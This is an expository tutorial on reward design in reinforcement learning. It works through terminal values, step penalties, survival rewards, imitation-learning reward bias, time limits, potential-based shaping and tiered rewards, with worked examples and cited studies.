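A terminal state has a value of zero because no rewards or penalties follow it. If failure also ends the episode, failing early can be worth more than taking the penalized steps needed to finish the task. This is why the agent on the 4-by-3 grid heads for the bad exit when the step penalty is large.

Suppose the goal gives a reward of 10 and is 20 steps away, while a failure exit gives a reward of -5 and is one step away. Each step has a penalty of 1, and there is no discount. Walking to the goal has a value of $10 - 20 = -10$, and taking the failure exit has a value of $-5 - 1 = -6$, so the best policy is to take the failure exit.

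### When giving up is the best policy

Let the goal be $n$ steps away with a reward of $g$, and the failure exit $m$ steps away with a failure charge of $f$. Failing is better when $-f - cm > g - cn$, or

$$c\,(n - m) > g + f .$$

The left side is the step penalties the agent avoids by failing, and the right side is the goal reward it gives up plus the failure penalty. In the example, the agent avoids 19 in step penalties and loses 15.

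A designer can fix this by changing any of the three numbers. With the other two fixed, the agent walks to the goal if $g$ is above 14, if $c$ is below $15/19$ (about 0.79), or if $f$ is above 9. A failure penalty above 19, the total step penalty avoided by failing early, works even if the goal reward is zero. The fix must work from the most distant starting point. With the original numbers and a failure exit always one step away, the agent finishes from up to 15 steps away, is indifferent at 16, and fails from farther away.

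Discounting limits how much penalty the agent can avoid by ending early. With a step penalty of $c$, the discounted total is only $c/(1-\gamma)$ even if the episode never ends, and a failure penalty above $c\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is enough to make failing early worse than continuing to the goal, however far away it is. For $c = 1$, that threshold is 9 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 99 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Without discounting, no single finite failure penalty is enough for every distance.

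These conditions compare the best ways of reaching each exit, but a learning agent starts with a bad policy. If the same failure exit is next to cell 4 of the corridor, the best policy from that cell is worth 6, failing is worth −6, and the coin-tossing policy is worth −10. An agent that estimates the corridor's value from its own early wandering would therefore prefer to fail, and if it fails every time, it never learns how short the walk to the goal is.

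Designers of walking robots guard against this with a survival reward, which adds a constant amount for every step before the episode ends. In *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025), a training episode ends when the robot's head or torso touches the ground, or when the head and torso collide with each other. Other terms penalise joint torques and jerky actions. The survival reward is meant to keep the policy from learning to end episodes early at the beginning of training. *HuMBLE* (2026), another system for legged robots, uses a constant survival reward for the same purpose.

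### When every step pays

A survival reward creates the opposite problem if the episode ends in success. Let every step pay $b$, including the one that reaches the goal. An agent that finishes gives up all later payments, which are worth $b\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ at the moment it finishes. It avoids the goal forever if

$$\frac{b\,\gamma}{1-\gamma} > g .$$

With $g = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, any $b$ above about 0.101, roughly a hundredth of the goal reward, stops the agent from finishing. Without discounting, any positive $b$ stops it.

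An exercise in *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence Exam Prep 4 Solutions* has an agent that can move back and forth between two states for a reward of 1 per move, or leave from one of them for a reward of 100. At $\gamma = 0.5$, moving forever is worth 2, so the agent should leave. With no discount, it should keep moving forever. The two options tie at $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting in practice.

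In some tasks, the aim is to keep the episode going. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a cart that has to keep a hinged pole upright, with a reward of 1 for every step until the pole falls. This reward gives the agent an incentive to prolong the episode, which is what the designer wants.

### Adding a constant to every reward

In a task that never ends, adding a constant $k$ to every reward shifts every value by $k/(1-\gamma)$ and leaves the best policy unchanged. The best policy therefore depends on the differences between rewards, not on whether they are positive or negative.

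In an episode of $T$ steps, the same constant adds $k(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$, or $kT$ without a discount. The agent's policy affects $T$, so the constant can change which policy is best. A negative constant is simply a step penalty. The opening example, with its goal 20 steps away, goes through three different best policies as the constant rises:

| Added to every reward | Walk to the goal | Take the failure exit | Never finish | Best |
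|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −6 | −∞ | fail |
| 1 | 10 | −5 | 0 | walk to the goal |
| 2 | 30 | −4 | +∞ | never finish |

This matters for algorithms that routinely shift rewards. *Reward Centering* (2024) subtracts an estimate of the average reward from each reward, which makes learning in continuing tasks faster and more robust, but it warns against doing this in episodic tasks. If every step towards a goal has the same negative reward, centering makes every reward zero, so an agent that never reaches the goal gets the same return as one that reaches it quickly.

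Episodic and continuing tasks differ here because of a convention. Sutton and Barto represent the end of an episode as an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and gives a reward of zero forever. If a designer added $k$ to that reward as well, every discounted value would shift by $k/(1-\gamma)$, as in a continuing task, and the ranking of policies would stay the same. In practice, designers change the other rewards and leave this one at zero.

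*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) studies AIμ, an idealised agent that knows its environment exactly and maximises expected reward. In this model, death is equivalent to a state with a reward of zero. The paper proves that, when rewards are bounded, the agent avoids actions that lead to certain immediate death if rewards are never negative and seeks them if rewards are all negative. Shifting the reward range from $[0,1]$ to $[-1,0]$ therefore changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best.

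*Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) describes a terminal value of zero as an implicit bias that many users don't know about, and proposes giving terminal states a deliberately low value instead. This makes sense if episodes end in failure, but if they end at the goal, a low terminal value would discourage the agent from reaching it.

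### Reward bias in imitation learning

In imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations, the choice of reward formula can fix the reward's sign before training begins. That sign is less obvious than it is when a designer writes the rewards directly. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a classifier, the discriminator, to estimate the probability $D$ that a given state and action came from the expert. The agent's reward rises with $D$. Two common formulas for it are $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative, and $\log D$, which is never positive.

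*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) applies the positive formula to a task with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A looping agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the agent's, so the ideal discriminator gives it $D = 1/2$. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the agent's, so $D = 2/3$. The expert never steps back from 2 to 1, so that step gets $D = 0$. In base-10 logarithms, the rewards for these three steps are 0.301, 0.477 and 0.

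At $\gamma = 0.99$, the expert's route has a return of $0.301 + 0.99 \times 0.477 = 0.773$. The loop collects the first reward twice and has a return of 1.059, so imitating the expert exactly is not the best policy. The expert's route would have the higher return only if the reward for the step from 1 to 2 were below about 2% of the reward for reaching the goal, and here it is 63%.

The bias can also make an algorithm look better than it is. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. Kostrikov and colleagues trained it without demonstrations, using a discriminator that had learned nothing and always output 0.5, so every step earned the same positive reward. The robot still scored about 1,000, a third of the expert's score, and beat a policy trained to copy the expert's demonstrations directly.

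The agent with the positive reward completely failed to recover the expert's policy in two tasks where speed mattered. In one, a simulated Kuka robot arm had to reach one of three blocks as quickly as possible. In the other, it had to push one block next to another. The agent learned from 600 human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality.

The fix is to learn a reward for the absorbing state too. Kostrikov and colleagues add an indicator to the state that marks the end of an episode, so the discriminator can learn whether the expert's episodes end there. The return from the last step becomes

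$$r(s_T, a_T) + \sum_{t=T+1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,t-T}\, r(s_{\text{end}}) .$$

If the absorbing state in the three-state task had a reward of 0.301 per step and the other rewards stayed the same, the agent would keep receiving reward after finishing, and the expert's route would have a return 0.30 higher than the loop's. With learned absorbing-state rewards, the Kuka agent quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations.

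Later studies mostly confirmed the diagnosis. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks. In five of these, episodes vary in length and longer episodes go with better behaviour. On those five, the positive reward did much better than the alternatives, but adding the absorbing state removed this advantage. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) found that always-positive rewards were enough to solve Hopper, but not a task with a two-legged walker. Always-negative rewards worked for lifting an object with a robot arm, but not for a harder assembly task. Since the sign of the reward can be enough to solve an easy benchmark, success on such a benchmark is poor evidence of imitation.

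*DERAIL* (2020) tests whether an algorithm is biased towards short or long episodes, using two tasks with the same three states. In both tasks, the agent can either alternate between two of the states until time runs out or end the episode early. All rewards are +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so a biased algorithm does well on one and badly on the other.

Learning a single reward for the end of an episode has a weakness, though, because episodes can end in more than one way. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tested this on five small grid tasks. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends it but only the red one counts. In RedBlueDoors the agent has to open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode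 either way. In DistShift, lava ends it too. The success rates were:

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive, $-\log(1-D)$ | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always negative, $\log D$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Same negative reward for every step | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Learned absorbing-state reward | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
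| Either sign, $\log D - \log(1-D)$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

In the third row, the discriminator has learned nothing, and the agent solves Empty only because ending the episode sooner gives it a higher return. The last row, which Jena and colleagues call a neutral reward, did best because the agent now receives a penalty for every non-expert step in a loop. The exact gaps are somewhat uncertain because the results come from three training runs per method and from Jena and colleagues' own version of the absorbing-state algorithm.

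The neutral reward is not a general solution either. All five tasks favour short episodes. Kostrikov and colleagues had already pointed out that the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy actions early in training, so a neutral reward is mostly negative at first. In a task like Hopper, the agent then tends to end the episode early.

More recent algorithms still have to deal with the zero value given to terminal states. *LS-IQ* (2023) computes the absorbing state's value directly as $r/(1-\gamma)$, which Kostrikov and colleagues had found much less stable than learning it. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes robots that put off completing a manipulation task because their learned rewards are positive. It remedies this by subtracting the largest possible reward, which makes the reward at every step negative. This replaces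 a bias toward survival with a bias toward termination, which is useful as long as success is the only way to end the episode.

### Deadlines and training cut-offs

Many episodes end at a time limit. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two cases that need opposite treatment. In the first, the limit is part of the task, as in a game that lasts ten minutes. In the second, the task would have continued, but training resets the simulator so that the agent sees more varied situations.

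If there is a real deadline and the state doesn't include the time left, the state lacks the Markov property. Pardo and colleagues give the example of a car stuck in a slow queue, which earns a reward of 1 if it reaches an exit before time runs out. On each step, staying in the queue moves the car forward one slot with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8, but with probability 0.1 it causes a crash that ends the episode.

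A car one slot from the exit with one step left should overtake, because overtaking succeeds with probability 0.8 and waiting with probability 0.5. With two steps left, it should wait first. Waiting and then overtaking if necessary succeeds with probability $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.90$, while overtaking twice if necessary succeeds with probability $0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.88$. The car is in the same place in both cases, so an agent that sees only its position can't choose correctly in both.

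The missing clock also corrupts the values. Pardo and colleagues use a grid with goals worth 50 and 20, a penalty of 1 per move, no penalty for standing still and a limit of three steps. Q-learning without the time left gives the cells beside the larger goal a value of 49. For a cell two steps away, the clock runs out on a third of the updates, so the value settles at

$$-1 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.99 \times 49 = 31.3 .$$

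The correct value is 47.5 if at least two steps remain and 0 if only one does. Repeating the calculation for a cell four steps away gives about 12, even though no episode is long enough to reach the goal from there. The agent therefore sets off and incurs step penalties for moves that achieve nothing. If the state includes the number of steps remaining, the agent learns to stand still when it can't reach the goal in time.

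An agent can behave differently when its input includes the time remaining. In Hopper, which rewards forward movement, an agent given the time left before a 300-step deadline learned to throw itself forward at the last moment and fall. Without that input and without discounting, the agent sometimes learned to stay in place and collect the survival reward.

Such a dive is useless if the robot is supposed to keep hopping after training. For a training cut-off, the state therefore needs no clock, but the update must still count the value of the last state. The target for an ordinary TD update is

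$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself ended} \\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a cut-off.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a robot could walk forever with a reward of 1 per step. At $\gamma = 0.99$ its value is 100. If training stops each episode after 200 steps and treats the cut-off as a real ending, one update in 200 has a target of 1 instead of $1 + 0.99V$. If all moments of the walk look alike to the agent, the estimate settles where

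$$V = 1 + 0.99 \times \tfrac{199}{200}\, V ,$$

which gives about 67. The mistake has the same effect as lowering $\gamma$ to 0.985. If the rewards are negative, the error goes the other way, and an agent that is stuck when the clock runs out overestimates the value of being stuck.

With the corrected target, Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper on episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. The correction also helped agents learn from stored experience. Earlier work had found that storing many old steps badly slowed Q-learning on a grid with a penalty of 1 per step and a 200-step limit. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this result. When they then included the value of the last state whenever the time limit cut an episode off, learning became much faster and the size of the store made almost no difference.

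Standard software now supports the distinction. Gymnasium, the most widely used interface for reinforcement-learning tasks, returns two signals after each step: `terminated` when the task has ended and `truncated` when something outside the task, usually a time limit, has cut the episode short. Its predecessor, Gym, long had a single `done` signal for both. Stable-Baselines3, a popular collection of algorithms, counts the last state's value after a time-out by default. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) uses both libraries in its experiments. On the project page for the time-limits paper, Pardo (2018) recommends a third library, Tonic, which supports both treatments.

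Gymnasium's standard time limit marks every time-out as a truncation, which suits limits that are only training cut-offs. If a task has a real deadline, its designer needs to report reaching the deadline as a termination and add the remaining time to the state. Gymnasium has a ready-made wrapper for adding the time.

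## Reward terms that speed up learning

In a discounted task with a single goal, a goal reward and a step penalty have the same best policy, but an agent can take far longer to learn it from one than from the other. Most of this difference arises before the agent first reaches the goal.

### Searching with no signal

Suppose Q-learning starts with every action value at zero and the only reward is at the goal. Until the agent first reaches the goal, each update combines a reward of zero with a next value of zero, so every action value stays at zero. An action the agent has tried a hundred times has the same value as one it has never tried. An agent that breaks ties at random will wander at random, while one that breaks them by a fixed rule may repeat the same loop forever.

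How long the wandering takes depends on the layout. In the corridor, a wrong step sets the agent back by only one cell. Starting $n$ cells from the goal with the wall right behind it, a coin-tossing agent needs $n(n+1)$ steps on average, which is 20 for 4 cells and 3,540 for 59. The wandering takes much longer if one mistake undoes all the progress. Take a line of 20 states where the right action leads to the next state and the wrong action, available everywhere except the start, leads back to the start. The agent then needs 19 correct guesses in a row, which takes about 1.57 million steps on average, and each state added to the line roughly doubles that.

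Steven Whitehead showed in 1991 that the number of steps needed to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states. This was puzzling because other researchers were reporting good results with the same kind of algorithm. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, traced the exponential growth to the choice of rewards and initial values. If all initial values are zero and the agent receives −1 per step, the number of steps grows at most with the cube of the number of states.

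Suppose the agent is in cell 2 of the corridor and steps away from the goal. That action's value drops to −1. When the agent next returns to cell 2, it steps towards the goal, because that action's value is still 0. With only a goal reward, both values would still be 0 and the agent would choose at random again. The penalty makes tried actions look worse than untried ones, so an agent that always picks the action with the highest value ends up exploring.

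A short calculation gives the bound. Assume a learning rate of 1, no discount, and moves that have only one outcome and always change the state. Let $V(s)$ be the highest current action value in $s$. The agent picks an action with this value, and the update replaces it with $-1 + V(s')$. The sum of all action values therefore falls by

$$1 + V(s) - V(s') .$$

The update doesn't change any values in $s'$, so $V(s')$ is the same when the agent arrives there and when it chooses its next action. Over a whole walk, the $V$ terms therefore cancel, except the start's initial value and the goal's value, which are both zero, so after $T$ steps the sum has fallen by exactly $T$.

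But the sum can't fall below the sum of the true values, because every value starts at or above its true value, and an update from values that are correct or too high can't give a result that is too low. The number of steps is therefore at most the sum of the true distances, counted over all actions. In the line of 20 states, the right actions contribute $1 + 2 + \cdots + 20 = 210$ and each of the 19 wrong actions contributes 21, so the total is 609. The agent always finds the goal within 609 steps, compared with an average of 1.57 million without the penalty.

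With $n$ states and at most $n$ actions in each, the same sum has at most $n^2$ terms of at most about $n$ each, so it grows no faster than $n^3$. Koenig and Simmons show in *Exploration with and without a Map* that no algorithm can improve on this order of growth if it can learn what an action does only by trying it. In one family of tasks, every such algorithm can need $(n^3 - n)/6$ steps. Remembering a map can still save many steps in other tasks. In another family, with 101 states, Q-learning can need at least 62,475 steps, while a version that uses a map to take the shortest known route to the next untried action needs at most 3,974.

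These bounds cover only the time to first reach the goal, not the time needed to learn the best route. They also require actions to have predictable outcomes. Koenig warns that when outcomes are random, a run of bad luck can push an action's estimated value below its true value. An agent that always picks the action with the highest estimate may then avoid that action forever.

### Optimistic initial values

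Zero works as a starting value with a step penalty because all the true values are negative. An initial value at least as high as the true one is called optimistic, and it can drive exploration without any penalty. Koenig and Simmons (1996) describe both penalizing the agent for acting and changing its initial values in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*.

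Suppose the goal reward is 1, there is no step penalty, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and all action values start at 1. The first action that doesn't reach the goal has a reward of 0 and leads to a state valued at 1, so its value drops to 0.9, again below the value of the untried actions. The cubic bound applies here too, and Koenig proves it by translating between the values of an agent with the goal reward and those of an agent with the undiscounted step penalty. When the goal is $n$ steps away, the value is $\gamma^{n-1}$ for the first agent and $-n$ for the second. If their initial values correspond under this translation and they break ties the same way, both agents take the same actions.

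The starting values also have to be optimistic about rewards the agent has not yet found. In the corridor with the second exit, suppose the step penalty is 1 and all values start at zero. If the agent takes the small exit from cell 4 first, that action's value rises to 3. Stepping towards the goal still has an estimated value of 0, although its true value is 6, so an agent that always picks the action with the highest value will take the small exit in every later episode. Starting all the values at 10 prevents this. Starting values that are far too high also slow learning, as in the earlier example where initial values of 100 took 94 sweeps to correct.

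### The action gap

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, look for properties of a reward that predict how fast an agent learns from it. One is the action gap, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state. If the gap is small, a small error in the value estimates can make the wrong action look best.

Their main test is a chain of 60 states with the start at one end and the goal at the other, 59 steps away, with $\gamma = 0.95$. The agent can move left or right. The gap in value between the two actions is smallest at the start, where the wrong action runs into the end of the chain and wastes one step.

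Sowerby and colleagues attach rewards to states, so a goal reward of 1 is worth $\gamma^{59}$ at the start of the walk. Wasting a step lowers this to $\gamma^{60}$, a loss of $\gamma^{59}(1-\gamma)$. With a step penalty of 1, wasting a step adds one more penalty at the end of the walk, which lowers the value at the start by $\gamma^{59}$. With both rewards, the total loss is the sum of these two losses.

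| Reward | Gap at the start | Value at $\gamma = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| +1 at the goal | $\gamma^{59}(1-\gamma)$ | 0.0024 |
| −1 per step | $\gamma^{59}$ | 0.0485 |
| Both | $\gamma^{59}(2-\gamma)$ | 0.0509 |

The step penalty's gap is larger by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 20 here. A one-step delay reduces the discounted goal reward by only 5% but adds a whole extra penalty. In Sowerby and colleagues' experiment, Q-learning was about as fast with the step penalty as with the combination, and slower with the goal reward alone.

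The gap can't be the whole explanation, though. Raising the goal reward to 20 makes its gap 0.0485, the same as the step penalty's. But an agent whose value estimates start at zero still wanders at random until it first reaches the goal, because multiplying every reward by 20 changes none of its choices. The 20-fold difference between the gaps depends on limiting rewards to between −1 and 1, as Sowerby and colleagues do. On this chain, it matters more whether values change before the agent first reaches the goal.

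The size of the gap matters when errors have a fixed size. Errors of up to 0.01 in each estimate can reverse the order of two values that differ by 0.0024, but not two that differ by 0.0485.

The other property measured is the subjective discount, which is how low the discount factor can go while the intended policy stays best with a gap of at least 0.01. A low subjective discount means that the agent can choose correctly without looking far ahead. For the step penalty, solving $\gamma^{59} = 0.01$ gives about 0.925. The combination gives 0.924. The goal reward alone never meets the requirement, because its gap is too small even at the actual discount factor of 0.95.

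Sowerby and colleagues generated about 10 million random rewards for the 4-by-3 grid to see how much the choice of reward matters. The intended policy was the best policy under only 5,000 of them, and the speed of Q-learning varied widely even among these. Rewards with a low subjective discount usually led to fast learning. Their algorithm for designing rewards produced −0.0223 per step, 0.6119 at the good exit and −1 at the bad one. With these values, the highest-valued action was the intended one in 88,364 of 100,000 steps, compared with 83,666 for the textbook's −0.04, +1 and −1. This is a modest gain over a reward that already included a step penalty.

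### Subgoals and dense rewards

Rewarding an agent along a long route is meant to help it learn, but can slow it down. Sowerby and colleagues placed 19 subgoals on the chain, one in every third state. Each subgoal had a reward of −0.7, the goal had +1, and every other state had −1. The agent learned more slowly from this than from the same reward without subgoals.

The reason is probably that moving back and forth between a subgoal and its neighbour gives a higher average reward than walking on. Moving back and forth reaches a subgoal every two steps, for an average of −0.85 per step, while walking on reaches one every three steps, for an average of −0.9. Walking on is better only because it ends the episode, and from the first subgoal the end is so far away that the advantage is small. If that subgoal is in the third state, walking to the goal has a value of −16.88 and going back and forth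 forever has a value of −16.92. The best policy is still to walk to the goal, but an agent with slightly wrong estimates can easily miss it.

Subgoal rewards that increased towards the goal lowered the subjective discount from about 0.95 to 0.82, and the agent learned significantly faster. The increase counteracts the discount and ensures that reaching the next subgoal always gives more reward than going back to the last one.

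A dense reward gives every state its own reward value. The best one that the design algorithm found had a subjective discount of only 0.21. All its intermediate rewards were negative, so no intermediate state could be more attractive than finishing. Sowerby and colleagues also tested a dense reward with an action gap close to zero, and the agent learned much worse from it. Both rewards gave feedback at every step, so frequent feedback alone isn't enough for an agent to learn well.

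### Potential-based shaping

Adding rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping. It can slow learning or even teach the agent the wrong behavior. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for progress towards it. They set no matching penalty for riding away, so the agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the progress reward on every lap.

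The same thing happens in the corridor if each step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. With the step penalty of 1, a step away from the goal gives a reward of $-1$ and the step back gives $3 - 1 = 2$, for a total of 1. Without a discount, the agent can repeat these two steps forever for an unlimited return.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids such mistakes. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state that can express a guess at how good the state is. On every step from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives the extra reward

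$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, these extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(S_{t+1}) - \Phi(S_t)\big] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(S_T) - \Phi(S_0).$$

The sum telescopes because the potential of each state along the way is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, with the same power of $\gamma$ both times. If the potential of every terminal state is zero, only $-\Phi(S_0)$ remains. If the episode never ends, the first term still vanishes as long as $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.

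The starting state fixes $\Phi(S_0)$ before the agent does anything, so shaping lowers the value of every policy from that state by the same amount. For action values,

$$Q_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s),$$

and since $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action, the best action is unchanged. The condition on terminal states is essential. A terminal potential above zero would act as an additional reward for finishing.

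In the bicycle example, a potential that rises as the goal gets nearer would add reward as the rider approaches the goal and subtract it again as the rider moves away. Ng and colleagues give ways to build potentials from distances and from subgoals. They also prove that, without further assumptions about the task, any other change to the rewards may alter the best policy, except multiplying them all by a positive number. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to cases where the designer has certain kinds of knowledge about how actions lead from state to state.

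An ideal potential is the optimal value. In the corridor this is $\Phi(n) = 10 - n$, with zero at the goal. A step towards the goal from cell 3 then has a reward of $-1 + 8 - 7 = 0$, and the last step has $9 + 0 - 9 = 0$. A step away has $-1 - 1 = -2$, or −1 at the wall. The agent can now identify the best action from the immediate reward alone, without looking ahead. A designer who knew the optimal values would not need to train an agent, so in practice the potential is a rough estimate, such as one based on the straight-line distance to the goal.

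### Shaping as a choice of initial values

Shaping does less than it seems to when a table stores the values. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares an agent that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but adds $\Phi(s)$ to its initial action values. Suppose that both have had the same experiences, and that the second agent's values are still exactly $Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)$. Its next error is

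$$r + \gamma \max_{a'}\big[Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\big] - Q(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

Taking $\Phi(s')$ out of the maximum gives

$$r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

which is the shaped agent's error. Both agents therefore make the same correction, and their values keep differing by $\Phi(s)$. Most rules for choosing actions depend only on differences between the values in a state, including picking the highest one and exploring at random some fixed fraction of the time. Under such a rule, the two agents behave identically.

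A bad potential can therefore slow learning as much as bad initial values. Citing Koenig and Simmons, Wiewiora notes that if the potential is too low, the agent may need exponentially many steps to find the goal.

Even with a perfect potential, learning speed depends on the initial value estimates. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the optimal values as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid. After shaping, every optimal action has a true value of zero and every other action a negative one. If all estimates start at zero, an optimal action the agent has tried doesn't stand out from the untried ones. In the paper, learning is fastest when the estimates start slightly below zero. The estimate for the first optimal action the agent tries then rises above the rest, and the agent can stop searching in that state.

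This use of pessimism works only because the potential already contains the answer. Without such knowledge, pessimistic values stop the agent from exploring.

The equivalence has limits. With a continuous range of states or a neural network, setting the initial values to match a potential is often awkward, while adding a shaping reward is easy. Some forms of shaping also speed up learning in algorithms that build a model of the task, according to a proof cited in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025).

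### Why a step penalty is not pure shaping

A constant step penalty looks like shaping with a constant potential. Give every non-terminal state the potential

$$\Phi = \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

and every terminal state zero. On an ordinary step, the shaping reward is $\gamma\Phi - \Phi = -(1-\gamma)\Phi = -c$, exactly the step penalty. On the last step, however, it is $0 - \Phi = -c/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $c = 1$, shaping would charge 10 for the last step, whereas the step penalty charges 1.

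A step penalty therefore equals shaping plus a bonus for ending the episode, whose size is

$$\frac{c}{1-\gamma} - c = \frac{c\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

The shaping part can't change the best policy, so any effect the step penalty has on that policy must come from the bonus. With a single goal, the bonus just makes the goal reward larger. If the episode can also end in failure, the agent gets the same bonus for failing, and the designer has to cancel it with a failure penalty. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $c = 1$ the bonus is 9, which was also the failure penalty needed to keep an agent from giving up at any distance from the goal. A task that never ends has no last step and therefore no bonus, so the step penalty doesn't change the best policy.

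We can check this on the corridor with exits worth 10 and 4. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $c = 2$, the bonus is 18, so the task has the same best policy as one with exits worth 28 and 22 and no step penalty. In that second task, the goal is worth $0.729 \times 28 = 20.4$ from cell 4 and the small exit is worth 22, so the agent should take the small exit. In the original task, with the step penalties, the goal is worth 0.4 and the small exit 2. Both values are lower by the potential of 20, so the small exit is still the better choice.

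Together with Wiewiora's result, this explains why step penalties and optimistic starting values, the two remedies for slow exploration, work alike. An agent that starts with all its values at zero and has a step penalty of 1 at $\gamma = 0.9$ behaves exactly like one that has no step penalty, receives a bonus of 9 for finishing, and starts with all its values at 10.

### Tiered rewards

Sowerby's increasing subgoal rewards came from an algorithm that had to know the whole task. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, replace it with a rule that requires only a ranking of the states. The designer sorts the states into tiers from worst to best, with the goal at the top, and gives all states in a tier the same reward. The rewards must satisfy

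$$r_i < \frac{r_{i+1}}{1-\gamma} \le 0 ,$$

so receiving a tier's reward once is worse than receiving the next tier's reward forever. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the rewards from the top down could be 0, −1, −11, −111 and so on.

With only obstacles, ordinary states and goals, the condition is looser. Hitting an obstacle must be worse than wandering forever, and reaching a goal must be better. Zhou, Raman and colleagues prove that the best policy is then never dominated. A policy is dominated if another policy is at least as likely to have reached a goal by every moment and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and does strictly better on one of these at some moment. The condition is easy to violate. Zhou, Raman and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of rewards for the 4-by-3 grid, all ranking the lava (the bad exit) below ordinary states and ordinary states below the goal. The best policy was dominated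 in 90.5% of cases. In one example, the rewards are −1 for lava, −0.9 for ordinary states and 0 for the goal, so entering the lava is penalized only slightly more than a single ordinary step.

Learning speed was measured on a grid where the agent has to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. Each flag moves the agent up a tier. Q-learning learned faster from the tiered reward than from a step penalty of 1 with +1 at the goal. With Q-values starting at zero, using the tier rewards as a potential to shape that step penalty made learning orders of magnitude slower than leaving the penalty unshaped.

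The cause is the negative potential. If the agent moves within a tier whose potential is −111, the shaping reward at $\gamma = 0.9$ is $0.9 \times (-111) + 111 = 11.1$. Even after the step penalty, the agent gains 10.1 for a step that achieves nothing. This doesn't change the best policy, since the telescoping proof also holds for negative potentials. But it makes tried actions look better than untried ones, so the agent keeps repeating them. In Wiewiora's terms, the agent starts with very pessimistic values. When all values started at 100,000, the shaped agent explored properly, though learning was still faster with the tiered reward.

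More tiers generally sped up learning with tabular methods, but not always with neural networks. Deep learning usually needs rewards in a small range, and scaling the tiers to lie between −1 and 0 makes the rewards for the upper tiers nearly equal. On a grid with four rooms, the rewards above the third tier were all within about a millionth of zero. Five tiers worked best there, and adding more slowed learning.

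### Does it carry over to neural networks?

The bound on the search assumes that the agent stores a separate value estimate for every action in every state. A neural network changes many estimates at once, so a penalty for one action can also lower the estimated value of actions the agent has never tried. Experiments are needed to show how much of the advantage remains with a neural network.

Mountain Car is a standard test in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In 2026, Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn trained deep Q-networks on a harder version with an extended valley, using either +1 at the goal or −1 per step, to study the effect of returning the car to the start at random moments during training. With the goal reward, moderate resetting meant the car found the goal more often and learned faster. With the step penalty, resetting barely changed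 the learning curves, though very frequent resets made them slightly worse. Zhou and colleagues conclude that exploration was no longer the main bottleneck under the step penalty, because the penalty gives the network something to learn from on every step.

This evidence is indirect because Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn tuned the settings separately for each reward. The best learning rate was 40 times higher with the step penalty, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the reward on speed. In the ordinary, shallower valley, resetting did not help with either reward, because the car easily found the goal without it.

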